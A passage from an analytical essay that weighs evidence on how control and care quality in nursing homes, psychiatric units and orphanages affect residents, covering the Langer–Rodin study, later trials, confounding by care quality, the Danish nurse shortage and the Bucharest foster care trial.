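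1.69 / √1.88 = 1.23

A gap that large would turn up by chance about 22 times in 100. The formula multiplies the ICC by 44, so even a value of 0.02 is not negligible.

The ICC can't be estimated from this study, because each message went to only one floor and any difference between floors could be the effect of the message, so the figure has to come from elsewhere. When Kerse, Peri and colleagues (2008) planned the trial in New Zealand care homes reported in *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls*, they used 0.02 for a mobility score. For falls they allowed for a design effect of 3.2, which would cut the z-score for the Connecticut deaths to 0.94. Even this adjustment is generous to the original study, since it adds uncertainty but does not correct for any bias from an unusually good or bad floor.

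### What came with the choices

Even a perfect comparison of the floors wouldn't isolate the effect of control, because a plant also gives its owner something to do every day and a reason to get out of the chair. According to McKnight's, Coyne thinks changes in health-related behaviour could explain why residents with plants or pets do better. A resident might get the same benefit from a plant that staff told her to water.

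Choice also makes life more predictable. A resident who decides to see the film on Thursday knows what she will be doing on Thursday. To separate the effects of control and predictability, researchers would need to compare people who can predict an event but not control it with people who can control it but not predict it. The second group is hard even to imagine, and several experiments on control have left it out, including one published in 1976 by Richard Schulz, who used an untreated group instead. If people with control do better than an untreated group, predictability could be the reason.

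The experiment changed residents' actual control only a little. Fourth-floor residents gained some daily choices, but they got no new power to refuse treatment, change the home's rules or move out. Much of the intervention was a speech telling them they were responsible for their own lives, so it may have raised their perceived control more than their real control. The study therefore tested the effect of small daily choices and encouragement on people who remained as dependent on the institution as before.

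### Larger and later trials

Kerse and colleagues avoided the problem of the two floors by assigning whole homes at random. They recruited 41 homes with 682 residents and assigned 21 homes to an activity programme and 20 to social visits. With that many homes, sunny rooms and good managers should be spread fairly evenly between the groups. The social visits were meant to ensure that residents in both groups got some attention from outside.

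In the activity homes, a nurse helped each resident choose a goal. The goal had to matter to the resident and lead to more physical activity, so a resident who most wanted to sleep later or eat alone could not have chosen that. The nurse then designed exercises from ordinary movements, such as standing up from a chair five times, twice a day, and trained the care assistants to supervise them.

After a year, the programme had made no overall difference to mobility, quality of life or falls. Residents with normal cognition kept slightly more of their reported function, but Kerse and colleagues doubted that the difference was clinically important. In the activity homes, 17 percent of residents died or moved to higher-level care, compared with 13 percent in the other homes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

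The nurses reported that 44 percent of the activity group did few or none of the sessions, which limits what the result can rule out. But more than half of the group reached their goal, and these residents were no more likely to improve in function than the rest of the group.

Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, designed a Danish trial that followed residents' own wishes more closely. Participants chose the daily activities they most wanted to keep up, improve or take up again, and staff built a 12-week programme around them. The main outcome was perceived autonomy, measured with six questions. Researchers assigned residents to groups by lot within each of nine homes, so both groups had the same building and managers. This keeps the effect of the programme separate from the effect of the home, but staff or other residents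 could have passed some of the treatment on to the comparison group.

The trial was small, though. Andresen and Puggaard wanted at least 60 people in each group but recruited 55 altogether, of whom 50 took part, 28 in the programme and 22 in usual care. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of programme. With 60 in each group, it would have had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5. The homes may also be unusual, since only nine of the 105 invited wanted to join. Compared with usual care, the programme added activity and attention as well as choice.

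| Trial | What residents could decide | What else differed | Assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and Rodin | Some daily choices, care of a plant | Talk by the administrator, activity, the floor itself | 2 floors |
| Kerse and colleagues | A personal goal that involved exercise | Exercise, nurse visits, supervision by staff | 41 homes |
| Andresen and Puggaard | Which activities to pursue | Activity, attention from staff | 55 residents in 9 homes |

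Langer and Rodin came closest to varying control, because their treatment consisted largely of letting residents make decisions that staff otherwise made, but their study had the weakest design of the three. The New Zealand trial had the strongest design, but it mostly tested exercise, so its lack of effect is weak evidence about choice. Residents did not gain any say over the rules of the house in any of the three studies.

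### Giving control and taking it away

These trials all gave something to people who had little control to begin with. The harm of entering an institution would come from losing control, and a loss may hurt more than a gain of the same size helps. (Avorn and Langer's puzzle trial, in which helpers took over part of a task, comes closer to a loss.)

The end of a trial can also give a hint about the effects of loss, because participants then lose whatever the treatment gave them. If they fall only to the level of people who never had the treatment, its benefit has worn off, but if they fall below it, the withdrawal itself may have harmed them.

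The New Zealand figures for residents with impaired cognition suggest the second pattern. The nurse's support lasted six months, after which the staff were supposed to carry on without her. The table gives the percentage of these residents whose depression score was above the cut-off.

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity programme | 41.9 | 48.5 | 63.8 |
| Social visits | 38.4 | 35.2 | 35.9 |

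Most of the rise in depression came in the second half of the year, after the nurse had left. Residents may have missed her, or goals they could no longer reach or remember may have made them miserable. Kerse and colleagues favour an explanation closer to the second, that goal setting may require normal cognition. The nurse's departure can't explain the smaller rise that came before it. Depression was also a secondary outcome, and the trial was too small for detailed subgroup comparisons.

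If withdrawal did cause the later rise, the rise would still be poor evidence about control, because these residents lost a visitor, some structure and some encouragement, while the decisions they could make about their lives hardly changed. To test the effect of losing control, researchers would have to continue the visits and take away only the choices.

### Rosenhan's patients and the Stanford prison

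Two other studies from the early 1970s did much to persuade the public that institutions themselves damage people. In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he and seven other sane volunteers had got into psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices. He wrote that they then behaved normally, but staff kept treating them as ill.

The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated Rosenhan's files for her 2019 book *The Great Pretender*. His hospital record showed that he had told doctors about much more than hearing voices, including thoughts of suicide, which makes their decision to admit him look a lot more reasonable. After a long search, Cahalan found only two other participants. One had liked his stay, and Rosenhan had left him out of the results.

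In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a university basement. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because the guards had become cruel and some prisoners were in distress. Thibault Le Texier searched the archives for a 2019 article in *American Psychologist* and found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that the guards hadn't known they were subjects too.

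Neither study could have isolated lost control, since the mock prisoners were humiliated as well as confined. People often cite the Stanford experiment to show that ordinary people with unchecked power over others will soon abuse it without prompting, but the archives weaken that argument. If the experimenters prompted the guards, the claim that powerlessness leads to mistreatment needs other support, such as inspection reports from real institutions. Rosenhan's study is likewise weak evidence that staff see illness in whatever a labelled person does. Real patients and prisoners have suffered both abuse and stigma, and the evidence for that does not depend on these two studies.

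### How far to discount a small study

Before relying on a small experiment about control, a reader can check the following:

1. How many units did the researchers assign at random? If each treatment went to one floor or ward, the study compares two places, however many people live in them.
2. What else changed along with control? Attention, activity and predictability are the usual suspects.
3. Do the raw counts reproduce the published result, and did the authors later correct it?
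4. How large would an effect have to be to reach significance in a sample of this size? If only an implausibly large effect could do so, the published estimate is probably too high.
5. How many outcomes did the researchers test? With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effect, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant.
6. Who dropped out or never answered, and did the raters know who had received the treatment?
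7. Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated the study?

The last two decades of psychology have made the fifth and seventh checks seem more important than they did in 1976. Brown and Gelman (2026), in *This is the reason for external replication*, apply them to Langer's later work on whether bruises heal faster when people think more time has passed. They argue that researchers who decide how to code and analyse their data after seeing it can get a significant result without intending to mislead anyone, and that only a replication by outsiders with a plan fixed in advance would settle the question.

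Langer's co-author on the bruise study and two colleagues disagree. In *Beyond Statistical Myopia*, Aungle, Chen and Holmes point out that critics had called one of her other findings unreplicable although nobody had tried an exact replication. Brown and Gelman accept that nobody can know how an untried replication would turn out, but answer that a claim doesn't become established science just because no one has tested it again. Both points apply to the nursing home study. Its age and fame add nothing to the evidence, and the correction doesn't show that Langer and Rodin were wrong.

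Hall goes too far when he concludes from the corrected z-score that there was no true effect on mortality. The confidence interval runs from 2 percentage points more deaths to 32 fewer, so it is compatible with no effect and also with a very large one. To show that an effect is absent or small, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter. The New Zealand trial comes closer. At 12 months its two groups averaged 14.5 and 14.9 on a 20-point scale of life satisfaction, and a rough interval calculated from the published standard errors runs from 1.5 points worse with the programme to 0.7 points better. That is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from the programme as staff delivered it.

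There is no comparable result for choice itself in either direction. The Connecticut study is weak evidence that small daily choices make residents a little happier, but its weakness is not evidence that they don't.

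## Correcting correlations between autonomy and wellbeing for care quality

Experiments that give residents more choice are rare, but many researchers have asked residents how autonomous and how well they feel. Bradshaw and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.33 between autonomy and wellbeing from 18 such studies. They calculated a correlation of −0.16 between being controlled and wellbeing from only eight, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.27 to −0.06. Their review covered 2,668 people in 30 reports, 19 with statistics and 11 with interviews.

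Both figures are pooled raw correlations. Bradshaw and colleagues checked whether the results varied with country, age, sex, type of outcome and risk of bias, but did not adjust for quality of care. They name "an absence of longitudinal or experimental evidence" as a limitation, although they cite two trials and a Dutch study that followed residents over several months. The correlations therefore don't show whether autonomy makes residents feel better.

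### The questions behind the correlation

Studies typically measure autonomy by asking residents whether they have a sense of choice and freedom, or whether they do what really interests them. A resident who has lost interest in everything would score low on the second question whatever the house rules. Loss of interest is also a symptom of depression, so part of the correlation between autonomy and wellbeing may arise because both measures capture it.

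This problem is clearer in the results for being controlled. They include amotivation, or a lack of drive, which had a correlation of −0.27 with wellness. A resident without drive may have given up because staff decide everything, but she may also be depressed for other reasons. External motivation, or acting for rewards or other outside reasons, is closer to being pressured by other people, and its correlation with wellness was only −0.04.

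Autonomy support, the feeling of being heard, respected and empowered, correlated with wellness at 0.26. Adjusting for care quality requires deciding whether a nurse who listens is providing choice or good care. *Caregiver interactions, perceived control, and meaning in life of elderly* uses a narrower measure, three questions about how much control residents think they have over their daily activities, living arrangements and social life.

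### Four explanations

Well-run homes may give residents both better care and more choice. Majchrowicz, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms*, surveyed 322 residents of three Polish and three Slovak homes. On scales from 1 to 5, the Slovak residents gave higher ratings to their influence over their own day (4.19 against 3.25), and also to privacy, safety, activities and how quickly staff responded. They were also more satisfied with their lives, and any of these differences could be the reason.

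Healthier residents may keep more choice. Moilanen and colleagues reviewed a survey of 391 Belgian residents in which those who could manage daily tasks by themselves had more autonomy. A man who can walk to the garden doesn't have to wait for someone to take him, and he probably also feels better because he can walk.

Contented people may also report more autonomy. Depressed residents in the Belgian survey had less autonomy, and Majchrowicz and colleagues point out that residents in a better mood may rate their home and its staff more favourably.

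Finally, autonomy may improve wellbeing. A resident who decides when to get up can sleep as long as she needs, and may feel less like a patient. All four explanations can be partly true, so researchers need to estimate how much of the 0.33 each one accounts for.

### How much good care could explain

A partial correlation is the correlation left between two measures after subtracting from each the part that a third measure predicts. With A for autonomy, W for wellness and Q for quality of care, the formula is:

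r(A,W given Q) = [r(A,W) − r(A,Q) × r(W,Q)] / √[(1 − r(A,Q)²) × (1 − r(W,Q)²)]

Bradshaw and colleagues provide only the first number on the right, 0.33. The other two have to be assumptions. If care correlates 0.5 with both autonomy and wellness, the result is:

(0.33 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.11

The table gives the results for other assumptions.

| Assumed correlation of care with autonomy | Assumed correlation of care with wellness | Autonomy and wellness after adjustment |
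|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | about 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

The adjusted correlation reaches zero when care quality's assumed correlations with autonomy and wellness multiply to 0.33. Care quality therefore has to correlate with both to explain the link between them. If it correlated 0.8 with autonomy but only 0.2 with wellness, the product would be 0.16, too small to explain the whole 0.33.

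The survey by Majchrowicz and colleagues helps to choose realistic values. Residents' overall rating of their care correlated 0.27 with life satisfaction in the Polish homes and 0.41 in the Slovak ones. Having a say in decisions about their care correlated 0.26 and 0.33 with life satisfaction. If we again assume that the overall care rating correlates 0.5 with having a say, the adjusted figures are 0.15 and 0.17. Good care would then explain about half of the link, or slightly less.

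The same survey can be used to adjust for health without assuming any inputs. Among the Slovak residents, independence in basic tasks such as washing and dressing correlated 0.29 with having a say and 0.18 with life satisfaction. Adjusting for this independence lowers the correlation between having a say and life satisfaction only from 0.33 to 0.30. The correlation between having a say and depressive symptoms weakens more, from −0.24 to −0.15, so health may explain more of it. These calculations are rough because some residents had no score for basic tasks, and the score doesn't capture pain, memory loss or heart disease.

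Imperfect measurement of care quality makes adjustments like these too small. Suppose that actual care quality correlates 0.5 with both autonomy and wellbeing, but the care questionnaire has a reliability of 0.64, meaning that 64 percent of the variation in its scores reflects real differences in care. The questionnaire scores would then correlate 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4 with each. Adjusting for these scores would leave a correlation of 0.20 between autonomy and wellbeing, while adjusting for actual care quality would leave 0.11. On the other hand, when the same residents rate their care, their choices and their lives, a cheerful person may rate all three highly, which inflates the correlations and can make care seem to explain more than it does.

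### Surveys that measured choice and care together

Killaspy, White and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of Longer Term Mental Health Facilities in Europe*, avoided that problem by asking different people about care and about wellbeing. The managers of 213 psychiatric units in ten countries each answered 145 questions, which produced scores for seven areas of care, including the living environment, treatment, human rights and support for patients' autonomy. Researchers then interviewed 1,750 patients about their quality of life and how much choice they had over matters such as meal times and the running of the unit.

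A multilevel model of the answers separated variation between units from variation between patients in the same unit. The table gives the percentage of the variation between units that each score accounted for, before any adjustment.

| Manager's score | Patients' choice | Patients' quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| All areas together | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Support for autonomy | 55.1 | 10.9 |
| Living environment | 35.7 | 11.3 |

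The square root of such a share gives a rough correlation between the units' averages. For the overall score, this correlation is 0.56 with choice and 0.03 with quality of life. Better units did give patients more choice, so an assumed correlation of 0.5 between care and autonomy looks reasonable. But good care could explain the 0.33 only if it also correlated with wellbeing, and there is almost no sign of that here.

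That is a limited point in favour of autonomy. The figures describe psychiatric units rather than nursing homes, and comparing units can give a different result from comparing the people inside them. The managers scored their own units. The researchers could not interview 29 percent of the selected patients because they were unable to give informed consent. Half of those interviewed had been in their unit for about two and a half years or more, long enough to get used to poor conditions and stop complaining about them.

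Killaspy and colleagues also concluded that patients' age, diagnosis and level of functioning explained much of the link between the unit scores and quality of life. *Quality of care and its determinants in longer term mental health facilities*, a further analysis of the 213 units, reports better care in smaller units and in those where not all patients were severely disabled. Staff may find it harder to provide good care or choice in a unit full of very ill people.

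The study also doesn't give the effect of autonomy with the rest of care held equal. Killaspy and colleagues put the seven scores into separate models because the scores were so closely related. Of the 28 correlations between pairs of scores, counting the overall score as an eighth, 21 were above 0.5 and nine were above 0.8. The effects of two scores that correlate at 0.8 can still be separated, but the correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8. The 213 units would then give about as much information as 77 units in which the two scores were unrelated. Researchers could learn more from the same effort by seeking out units with good care and strict rules, or poor care and loose rules.

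Studying a single home removes differences between homes. Kasser and Ryan (1999), in *The relation of psychological needs for autonomy and relatedness*, interviewed 50 residents of an American nursing home. Those who felt that staff, friends and relatives supported their autonomy did better on psychological measures, as did those with emotionally closer relationships. Personal autonomy was significantly related to whether residents died during the following year.

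The building and the manager were the same for everyone, so they can't explain these results. But staff can treat residents in the same corridor differently, and someone close to death may have little strength for making decisions. Moilanen and colleagues note that the more autonomous residents in this study also rated their health higher, which makes illness a plausible reason for the link between autonomy and deaths. The study could also exaggerate a weak link, because with only 50 people, correlations must be above about 0.28 to reach significance.

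### When adjustment removes a real effect

The calculations so far treat good care as a confounder. If residents' power to complain or leave makes staff provide better care, care is instead a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the benefit of control from the estimate.

The correlations alone can't distinguish these cases. Take the example in which care correlates 0.5 with both autonomy and wellness. A regression that includes care gives autonomy a coefficient of 0.11 and care a coefficient of 0.45, in standard deviations of wellness for each standard deviation of the predictor. The original correlation then splits into two parts:

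0.33 = 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.45

The second part is about 0.22. If good care produces both autonomy and wellness, the 0.22 is spurious, and giving residents more autonomy would improve their wellness by only 0.11. If autonomy improves care and care improves wellness, the 0.22 is a real benefit of autonomy that comes through better care, and the total effect is 0.33. Both accounts fit the data exactly. Both could also be partly true, because a good manager may give residents more say and then learn from their complaints.

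If care is a mediator, 0.11 is still the right estimate of the direct effect with care held equal, provided nothing else confounds it. But adjusting for a mediator can create a new bias. A resident who has no say might get excellent care because her daughter visits every day and keeps an eye on the staff. The visits also cheer her up. Among residents with equally good care, those without control may more often have a daughter like this, since they need one to get such care. The comparison would then make lost control look less harmful than it is. To avoid this, researchers would also have to record family visits and anything else that affects both care and mood.

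Health measures can have the same problem. Majchrowicz and colleagues used a scale of practical tasks such as cooking, shopping and laundry, and warned that residents may not do these tasks because the home does them. A resident who could cook but has no kitchen would get a low score for independence. Adjusting for that score as if it measured only health would remove part of the effect of living under the home's rules.

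### Following residents over time

Measuring autonomy and wellbeing at different times can help to show which came first. The Dutch study that Bradshaw and colleagues cite is Kloos, Trompetter and colleagues (2019), *Longitudinal associations of autonomy, relatedness, and competence*. Its 128 participants were physically frail residents of four nursing homes, with an average age of 85. They answered questions about autonomy, relatedness (closeness to others) and competence (feeling capable), then questions about depression and life satisfaction five to eight months later. Autonomy had the strongest relationship with both outcomes. Of the three, only autonomy was related to life satisfaction independently of the other two.

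The delay doesn't rule out that contented people report more autonomy, because contentment lasts. Suppose wellbeing at the start correlates 0.4 with reported autonomy and 0.7 with wellbeing six months later. Autonomy would then correlate 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 with later wellbeing even if it had no effect. To exclude this, researchers need to compare residents who started with the same wellbeing, and preferably the same care.

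Moilanen and colleagues also list a Spanish study that followed 104 older people for 20 months. Their autonomy and physical independence both declined in institutions. Illness could have taken away their choices, or they could have lost abilities because staff did everything for them. Majchrowicz and colleagues questioned each resident only once, in the summer of 2026, and call for longitudinal and experimental studies.

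### Autonomy as a basic need

Many researchers who study autonomy in care homes use self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. *Intrinsic Need Satisfaction* (Baard, Deci and Ryan, 2004) describes three innate psychological needs. Competence means succeeding at suitably difficult tasks and getting the results one wants. Relatedness means mutual respect and reliance between people. Autonomy means experiencing choice and feeling that one's actions start with oneself. According to Deci and Ryan (2000), people have poorer motivation, performance and wellbeing when their circumstances prevent them from meeting these needs.

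If autonomy is a need, and not just something most people like, lacking it should harm people in every culture, and plenty of company or comfort shouldn't fully make up for the loss. Theorists who call it a need can point to fairly consistent care-home data. Autonomy correlated 0.33 with psychological wellbeing and 0.28 with physical wellbeing, and the correlations for individual countries ranged from 0.21 in Belgium to 0.37 in France and China. Kloos and colleagues found that residents whose three needs were unequally satisfied tended to be worse off, and concluded that one need can't compensate for another.

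But China and Taiwan contributed one study each, so the evidence that the pattern holds across cultures is thin. Consistency across countries also wouldn't show which of the four explanations is right, since cheerful people might report more autonomy everywhere. Other results fit the theory less well. Being controlled was unrelated to physical wellbeing, and its estimated relationship with wellbeing in general was about zero in all-female samples. Bradshaw and colleagues warn against concluding that women benefit from being controlled. With eight studies, the difference between the sexes could easily be due to something else about the samples.

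These data make self-determination theory somewhat more plausible for frail older people, because a correlation near zero would have counted against it. They give little support to the claim that autonomy is a need rather than a common sign of a life that is going well. The theory depends more on experiments to support that claim.

Even if autonomy in this sense is a need, actual control might not be. Self-determination theorists recognise "autonomous reliance", in which people willingly let others take over. In the interviews that Bradshaw and colleagues reviewed, one resident could no longer manage on her own and didn't want to, and another described dependence as a feeling of safety. Autonomy correlated 0.39 with this willingness to rely on staff, higher than with any other outcome. But evidence from residents who willingly rely on staff can't show how people would fare if they had never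 agreed to do so.

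## Measuring what neglect and poor care do on their own

Adjusting a correlation for care quality removes only the part of care's influence that the questionnaire captures. Researchers can also look for events that changed people's care but left their control roughly the same, such as a shortage of nurses or an infant's move from an orphanage to a foster family. The change in health or wellbeing that follows is an estimate of the effect of care alone.

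In the earlier invented example, free people with good care scored 35 points more than people with neither control nor good care. Poor care lowered scores by 28 points among people without control. Subtracting that from 35 leaves 7 points, the direct effect of losing control under good care. Among free people, poor care lowered scores by 15 points, which leaves 20 as the direct effect of losing control under poor care. Researchers who want to know how losing control affects people who are well looked after therefore need to measure the harm of neglect among people who have little control. Nursing home residents and infants both fit that description fairly well.

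Real data rarely allow such a neat subtraction, because few events turn good care into outright neglect, and the studies below measure deaths, intelligence and weight more often than wellbeing. They are more useful for learning whether, and how, poor care can do serious harm without any large change in control.

### A nurse shortage in Denmark

In 1994 the Danish government began paying parents to take up to a year of leave for each child aged eight or under, partly in the hope that unemployed people would fill the vacant jobs. This didn't work for nurses, who were almost all women. The job required a licence, and national pay agreements prevented individual employers from offering more money to attract replacements. Among nurses with a baby under one, the share away from work for the year rose from 3 percent to about 23 percent.

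Friedrich and Hackmann (2017), in *The Returns to Nursing*, used the shortage as a natural experiment. They used the ages of nurses' children before the reform to predict how many nurses in each county would take leave. They then compared the change in deaths between counties expected to lose many nurses and counties expected to lose few. Simply comparing homes with more and fewer nurses would be misleading because homes with sicker residents may hire more nurses, but the ages of nurses' children are unlikely to depend on how ill the residents are.

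The reform cut the number of nurses in nursing homes by about 11 percent, or 1,200. The table shows the estimated effect on yearly deaths among people aged 85 and over in the first three years.

| Deaths | Before the reform | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In nursing homes, as a share of everyone that age | 7.8% | +1.0 | +13% |
| In hospitals, as a share of everyone that age | 5.5% | −0.1 | Not significant |
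| Anywhere, as a share of everyone that age | 16.0% | +0.8 | +5% |
| In nursing homes, as a share of residents | 32.2% | +5.1 | +16% |

The rise in total deaths matters because a shortage could have changed where people died without changing how many did. The published estimates imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 20 percent for the 13 percent figure. That range may be too narrow, since the comparison uses only about 15 counties and the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty with so few. In the journal version, Friedrich and Hackmann (2021) estimate that the number of nursing home nurses fell by 10 percent and again report a large increase in deaths.

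The likely mechanism is missed illness. Nurses in Danish nursing homes outnumbered doctors by about 300 to one, so it was usually a nurse who noticed that a resident needed to go to hospital. After the reform, the sickest residents went to hospital less often, and more residents died of heart, circulatory and lung diseases that a hospital could have treated. Hospitals also lost nurses and readmitted more patients, but their death rates didn't rise, probably because doctors there make more of the decisions. Friedrich told Kellogg Insight (*Nursing Shortages Cause Real Harm to Patients*, 2021) that nurses under time pressure spend less time with patients, which tends to lead to errors.

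The shortage probably also took some choices away from residents, such as when to go to bed, but untreated pneumonia explains a death much better than the loss of those choices does. If Friedrich and Hackmann had measured mood instead of deaths, lost choice would have been a serious rival explanation.

Nursing assistants also took leave, and homes replaced them, partly with newly trained people. Some of the harm could therefore come from assistants who were inexperienced or whom residents didn't know. That would still be a decline in care, but the missing nurses may not account for all the extra deaths.

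The share of people over 85 living in the understaffed homes also fell by 11 percent, and Friedrich and Hackmann attribute roughly a third of that fall to people who moved to other kinds of care. This partly explains why nursing home deaths, as a share of the whole elderly population, returned to their earlier level after 1996. Among those who still lived in the homes, the death rate seems to have stayed higher for longer. This result is less certain because the researchers had to identify nursing homes by the addresses of people who had died in one.

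These deaths followed the loss of about one nurse in nine. Danish homes had 0.32 nurses per resident before the reform, compared with about 0.25 in the United States. The same cut might do more damage where homes start with fewer nurses per resident.

### Buyouts of American nursing homes

Care can also change when a home gets a new owner. In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a company, often with borrowed money, aiming to make a profit within a few years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 bought by private-equity firms. They followed patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Most of these patients are recovering from a hospital procedure.

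After a buyout, nursing assistants worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient per day. Assistants do most of the hands-on work, such as cleaning and helping people move around. But the homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks.

The homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which hid some of the harm. In an ordinary regression, the risk of dying during the stay or the 90 days after it was only 2 percent higher. Gupta and colleagues used distance in place of random assignment. For patients who went to a private-equity home because it was closer, the risk rose by about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent. Pain and mobility also got worse, while the results for pressure sores depended on the method.

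The rise in deaths can't be attributed to a 3 percent cut in assistants' time alone, because the new owners also changed the homes' finances and kept some patients longer, and the study doesn't show how many of the deaths each change caused. But the pattern fits a loss of everyday help. Deaths rose by about 14 percent among patients with fewer illnesses and 8 percent among those with more, and the healthier patients probably depended less on the extra registered nurses.

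Buyouts may have reduced patients' control too. According to Better Care Playbook, an American website on health care, the study's first version found that patients were 50 percent more likely to receive antipsychotics, drugs that doctors generally advise against for older people. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group, says homes may have used them partly to make up for having fewer staff. Antipsychotics can sedate people, and a sedated patient decides less about her day. A staffing cut that leads to more sedation therefore both worsens care and reduces control, so the American study separates the two less well than the Danish one. But most of these patients could expect to go home fairly soon, so the extra deaths are unlikely to have been caused by the long-term loss of control that permanent residents face.

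### Why infants are a useful comparison

Unlike an adult, an infant has little control to lose when she enters an institution. Parents decide what a one-year-old eats, when she sleeps and where she lives, and in an orphanage the staff decide the same things. The main difference is how well they look after her. In Bucharest's institutions for young children, each caregiver had about 12 children, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review of research. A caregiver who divided a 12-hour day equally among them would have an hour for each child, including feeding and changing.

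Infants can usually get an adult to come by crying, and this is one important kind of control. In a crowded orphanage, crying may achieve nothing. Severe neglect therefore also takes away some control, though much less than an adult loses along with her home, money and freedom to go out.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions, began in 2001 in all six of the city's institutions for young children. Researchers screened 187 children and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*). The other 136 were between 6 and about 30 months old. The researchers drew names from a hat, sending 68 children to foster families and leaving 68 in institutional care (*Stress sensitization among severely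 neglected children and protection by social enrichment*). The project recruited and paid the foster parents, and its social workers supported them. Another 72 children who had never lived in an institution served as a comparison group.

At 18, people who had been randomly assigned to foster care scored 9 IQ points (0.6 standard deviations) higher than those assigned to stay in institutions, according to *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (2022). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person in the foster care group would score higher than about 73 percent of the other group. An analysis of intermediate steps suggested that better caregiving and more secure attachment explained part of the gain. But the researchers hadn't assigned children to different levels of attachment, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between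 the two groups.

The benefits went beyond IQ. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports less irritability at age 16 in the foster care group. The researchers have also combined nearly two decades of results on thinking, physical health, the brain and mental health. The senior author, Kathryn Humphreys, called the effects broad and long-lasting, according to Somers, writing for Vanderbilt University.

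The latest follow-up is less favourable. Mens and colleagues examined 139 participants at an average age of 22.6, of whom 47 had been in the foster care group and 46 in the group that stayed. The foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists, although the researchers had expected foster care to lower the risk of heart disease and diabetes. Blood pressure was similar in the two groups. The researchers tested 14 outcomes, so a difference or two could be due to chance, but earlier follow-ups had also found faster weight gain after foster care. This is possibly because underfed or stressed children grow quickly once their care improves, and some go on to gain too much weight. Foster care may therefore have helped these participants mentally while adding to one physical risk.

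The trial probably understates how much harm staying in an institution did. The researchers chose not to interfere with later placements, and some children in the institutional group eventually moved to families. The published comparisons keep all the children in the groups they were randomly assigned to. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but the two groups' lives differed less than they would have if every child had stayed in the assigned type of care.

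A second group of Romanian children shows how the harm depends on time spent in an institution. When the communist government fell in 1989, families in Britain adopted children from Romanian institutions. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes a study of 165 of these adoptees, who had spent between a few months and three and a half years in severe deprivation. *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out that hardly any children had left the institutions before 1989. The length of each child's stay therefore depended largely on when the government fell, and it is unlikely that healthier children had simply left sooner.

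Adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, according to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*. Many of those who had stayed longer still had problems as adults, including inattention, emotional symptoms and overfamiliarity with strangers. But their cognitive impairment did not last into adulthood. This is compatible with the 9-point difference in Bucharest, because every adoptee in the British study had moved to a relatively well-off family by the age of three and a half, while some of the Bucharest children who stayed behind spent much longer in institutions.

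### Stimulation and lasting attachment

A foster family changes many things for a child at once. She gets more conversation and play, probably different food, and one or two adults who are there every day. The Bucharest trial shows that these changes help as a whole, but it randomly assigned children to all of them together, so it can't separate their effects.

Stimulation and attachment are two parts of care quality that are especially worth separating. Stimulation means having things to do and people to talk to, which a large staff working in shifts could provide. Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular person to whom the child turns for comfort, so that person has to keep coming back. It is part of care quality because company is one of the needs that care has to meet. An institution could score well on staffing and activities even if nobody stays long enough for a child to become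 attached to them.

The psychologist Barbara Tizard studied British residential nurseries that, unlike the Romanian institutions, were well staffed. A child in a nursery with enough adults and toys but constantly changing staff has stimulation but no lasting attachment. If she learns to speak and reason normally but has trouble forming close relationships, lack of stimulation can't easily explain the trouble. If she falls behind in everything, poor attachment may damage more than relationships. Neither pattern could come from her deciding less, because a toddler decides little in a nursery or at home.

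Researchers can also improve care while children stay in the institution. A project in St Petersburg trained orphanage caregivers and reorganised the institutions so that children had more stable caregivers. *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* reports positive effects up to six years later. The children improved without moving to a family, so the project complements the Bucharest trial and is evidence that an institution's effects depend on how people run it.

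The same team later trained 25 professionals in Kazakhstan on three occasions over six months. The course covered 16 topics, including attachment, responsive care and how to change an institution, according to *Case report*. Responsive care again gives babies a little control over what happens next, because the caregiver answers their signals. That control may be part of what makes care good, in which case no experiment on infants could completely remove it from good care.

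Training alone can be much shorter. *Sustainability of effects and secondary long-term outcomes* followed up a trial that randomly assigned whole orphanages to a two-week workshop or no workshop. A year later, caregivers who had attended still reported less maltreatment of children and less approval of violent discipline. But these were self-reports, and a workshop against hitting children also teaches people not to admit to it. Reports from the children or outside observers would be better evidence.

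### Good and bad institutions

Bucharest's institutions were unusually depriving, so results from there don't describe orphanages in general. The Positive Outcomes for Orphans study sampled a much wider range of institutions, at six sites in Cambodia, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Tanzania. *Three-Year Change in the Wellbeing of Orphaned and Separated Children*, one of its reports, describes institutions ranging from small homes where caregivers live with the children to very large ones with shift workers who have no particular child to look after.

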